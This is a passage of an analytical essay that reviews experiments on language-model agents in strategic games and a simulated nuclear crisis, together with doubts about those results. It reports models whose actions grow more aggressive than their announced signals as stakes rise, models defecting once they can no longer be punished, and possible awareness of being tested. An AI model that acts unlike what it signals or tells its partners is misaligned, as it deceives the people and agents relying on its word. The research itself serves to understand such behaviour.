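Lorè and colleagues had each agent write and send one non-binding sentence before every round, and the effect was mostly good. In Snowdrift, the share of rounds in which agents changed their move fell by 52 percentage points on average. Across the four games, payoffs rose by between 0.4 and 1.0 per agent per round, and mutual yielding or its equivalent became more common. These agents played repeatedly and could respond to a broken promise in the next round, whereas Cobben and colleagues' models made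 a single choice. The two studies also used different models, so it isn't clear which difference matters most.

Payne's simulated crisis offers the clearest evidence that models' actions can depart from their announcements when the stakes rise. Overall, the models' actions matched their signals about 70% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 matched them in 72–75% of turns, and Gemini 3 Flash in about half. At low stakes, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time. In the middle range of escalation, 70% of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced, and at the highest levels 60% were.

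A partner that judged Claude by its early behaviour would therefore have trusted it just when its signals were becoming unreliable. A researcher who tests promises only in small, low-stakes games could make the same mistake. With the payoffs of the running example, a player does better by standing firm (5.04) than by yielding (4.84) against a partner that keeps 84% of its promises to yield. But if the partner breaks more of its promises when a crash would be more harmful, standing firm can end in disaster.

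GPT-5.2's most dramatic surprise was less deceptive than it first appears, and it shows that a record of empty threats can be as dangerous as a record of broken promises. In the game about regime survival, GPT-5.2 had spent many turns building a reputation for restraint, and two turns before the end its signal and its action matched at a low level. On the next turn, it signalled an escalation but held back. On its last turn, it signalled an expanded nuclear campaign and chose it, and an accident then produced the larger strike. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack because, based on GPT-5.2's earlier behaviour, it expected GPT-5.2 to do less than it signalled.

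Agents can also break an implicit promise by cooperating for many rounds and then defecting when they can no longer be punished. In Affonso's ten-round games, where the prompt announces the last round, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in round nine and never in round ten. GPT-4.1's cooperation rate fell from 47% to 1.5%, while Claude Opus 4.6's stayed at about 57%. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may not have reasoned backwards from the last round. The difference matters for bargaining because a partner can rely more safely on a model that values cooperation than on one that has only failed to reason backwards.

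Even in the more favourable results, messages help mainly when the two sides want compatible things and will meet again. They don't stop an agent from demanding 6. An agent that can verify a partner's commitment, as in the work on programs that read each other, has more reason to trust it than an agent that only reads the partner's announcements.

### Reasons to doubt the crisis results

The models' training data almost certainly included a great deal of writing about nuclear strategy. Gemini 3 Flash used Kahn's phrase "rationality of irrationality". Payne reports support for Schelling's ideas about commitment and Kahn's ideas about escalation, but a model trained on their work may repeat their arguments without providing independent evidence for them. The options in the simulation also follow Kahn's ladder of escalation, which may have prompted the models to reason in his terms.

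This objection weakens Payne's study as a test of strategic theory, but less so as a forecast, because any language model that a government consulted would have been trained on the same books. The small games have a similar problem. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash correctly named the type of game in over 95% of Cobben and colleagues' dilemmas, and a model that recognises Chicken may give the textbook answer. It can't do that as easily in a 20-turn crisis with an unfamiliar set of options.

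Framing is a more serious difficulty. Payne told the models that they led a superpower, often with vital territory or the survival of a regime at stake, and some profiles described a leader who tolerates risk. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories from their games and left only the payoffs, mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell from an average of 47% to almost nothing, and Claude 4.5 Opus's rate fell from 98% to zero. An alarming story might change a model's behaviour just as much.

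Payne acknowledges a related problem with his deadlines, which is that the games with deadlines use different scenarios from the games without them. He replies that each model behaved consistently across scenarios of the same kind, which is some evidence for a real deadline effect. Running each scenario both with and without a deadline would give stronger evidence, and would be fairly easy because his code is public.

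The models might also have guessed that they were playing a game. Cobben and colleagues checked for this in their own study by having another model read the reasoning behind 2,666 answers. It flagged signs of such awareness in nine (0.34%). The low rate is reassuring about their dilemmas, but the check covered only what the models wrote down, and only summaries of the reasoning were available for five of the ten models. A long simulated war with random accidents may also be easier to recognise as an exercise than a short business dilemma.

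Twenty-one games are also very few. A single game accounts for the difference between Gemini's rate of strategic nuclear war and Claude's. The reversal between Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, from 3–0 in open-ended games to 0–3 with deadlines, is based on six games. The absence of concessions is better supported because it holds for all 658 choices, but those choices come from three models and one set of instructions.

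Newer models have replaced all three, and Affonso's results suggest that these successors may behave quite differently. The cooperation rate fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's small models, but rose from 8% to 57% among Google's Flash models. A company that found its negotiating agent cautious in Chicken would therefore have to test it again after upgrading the underlying model, even if the game were a good predictor.
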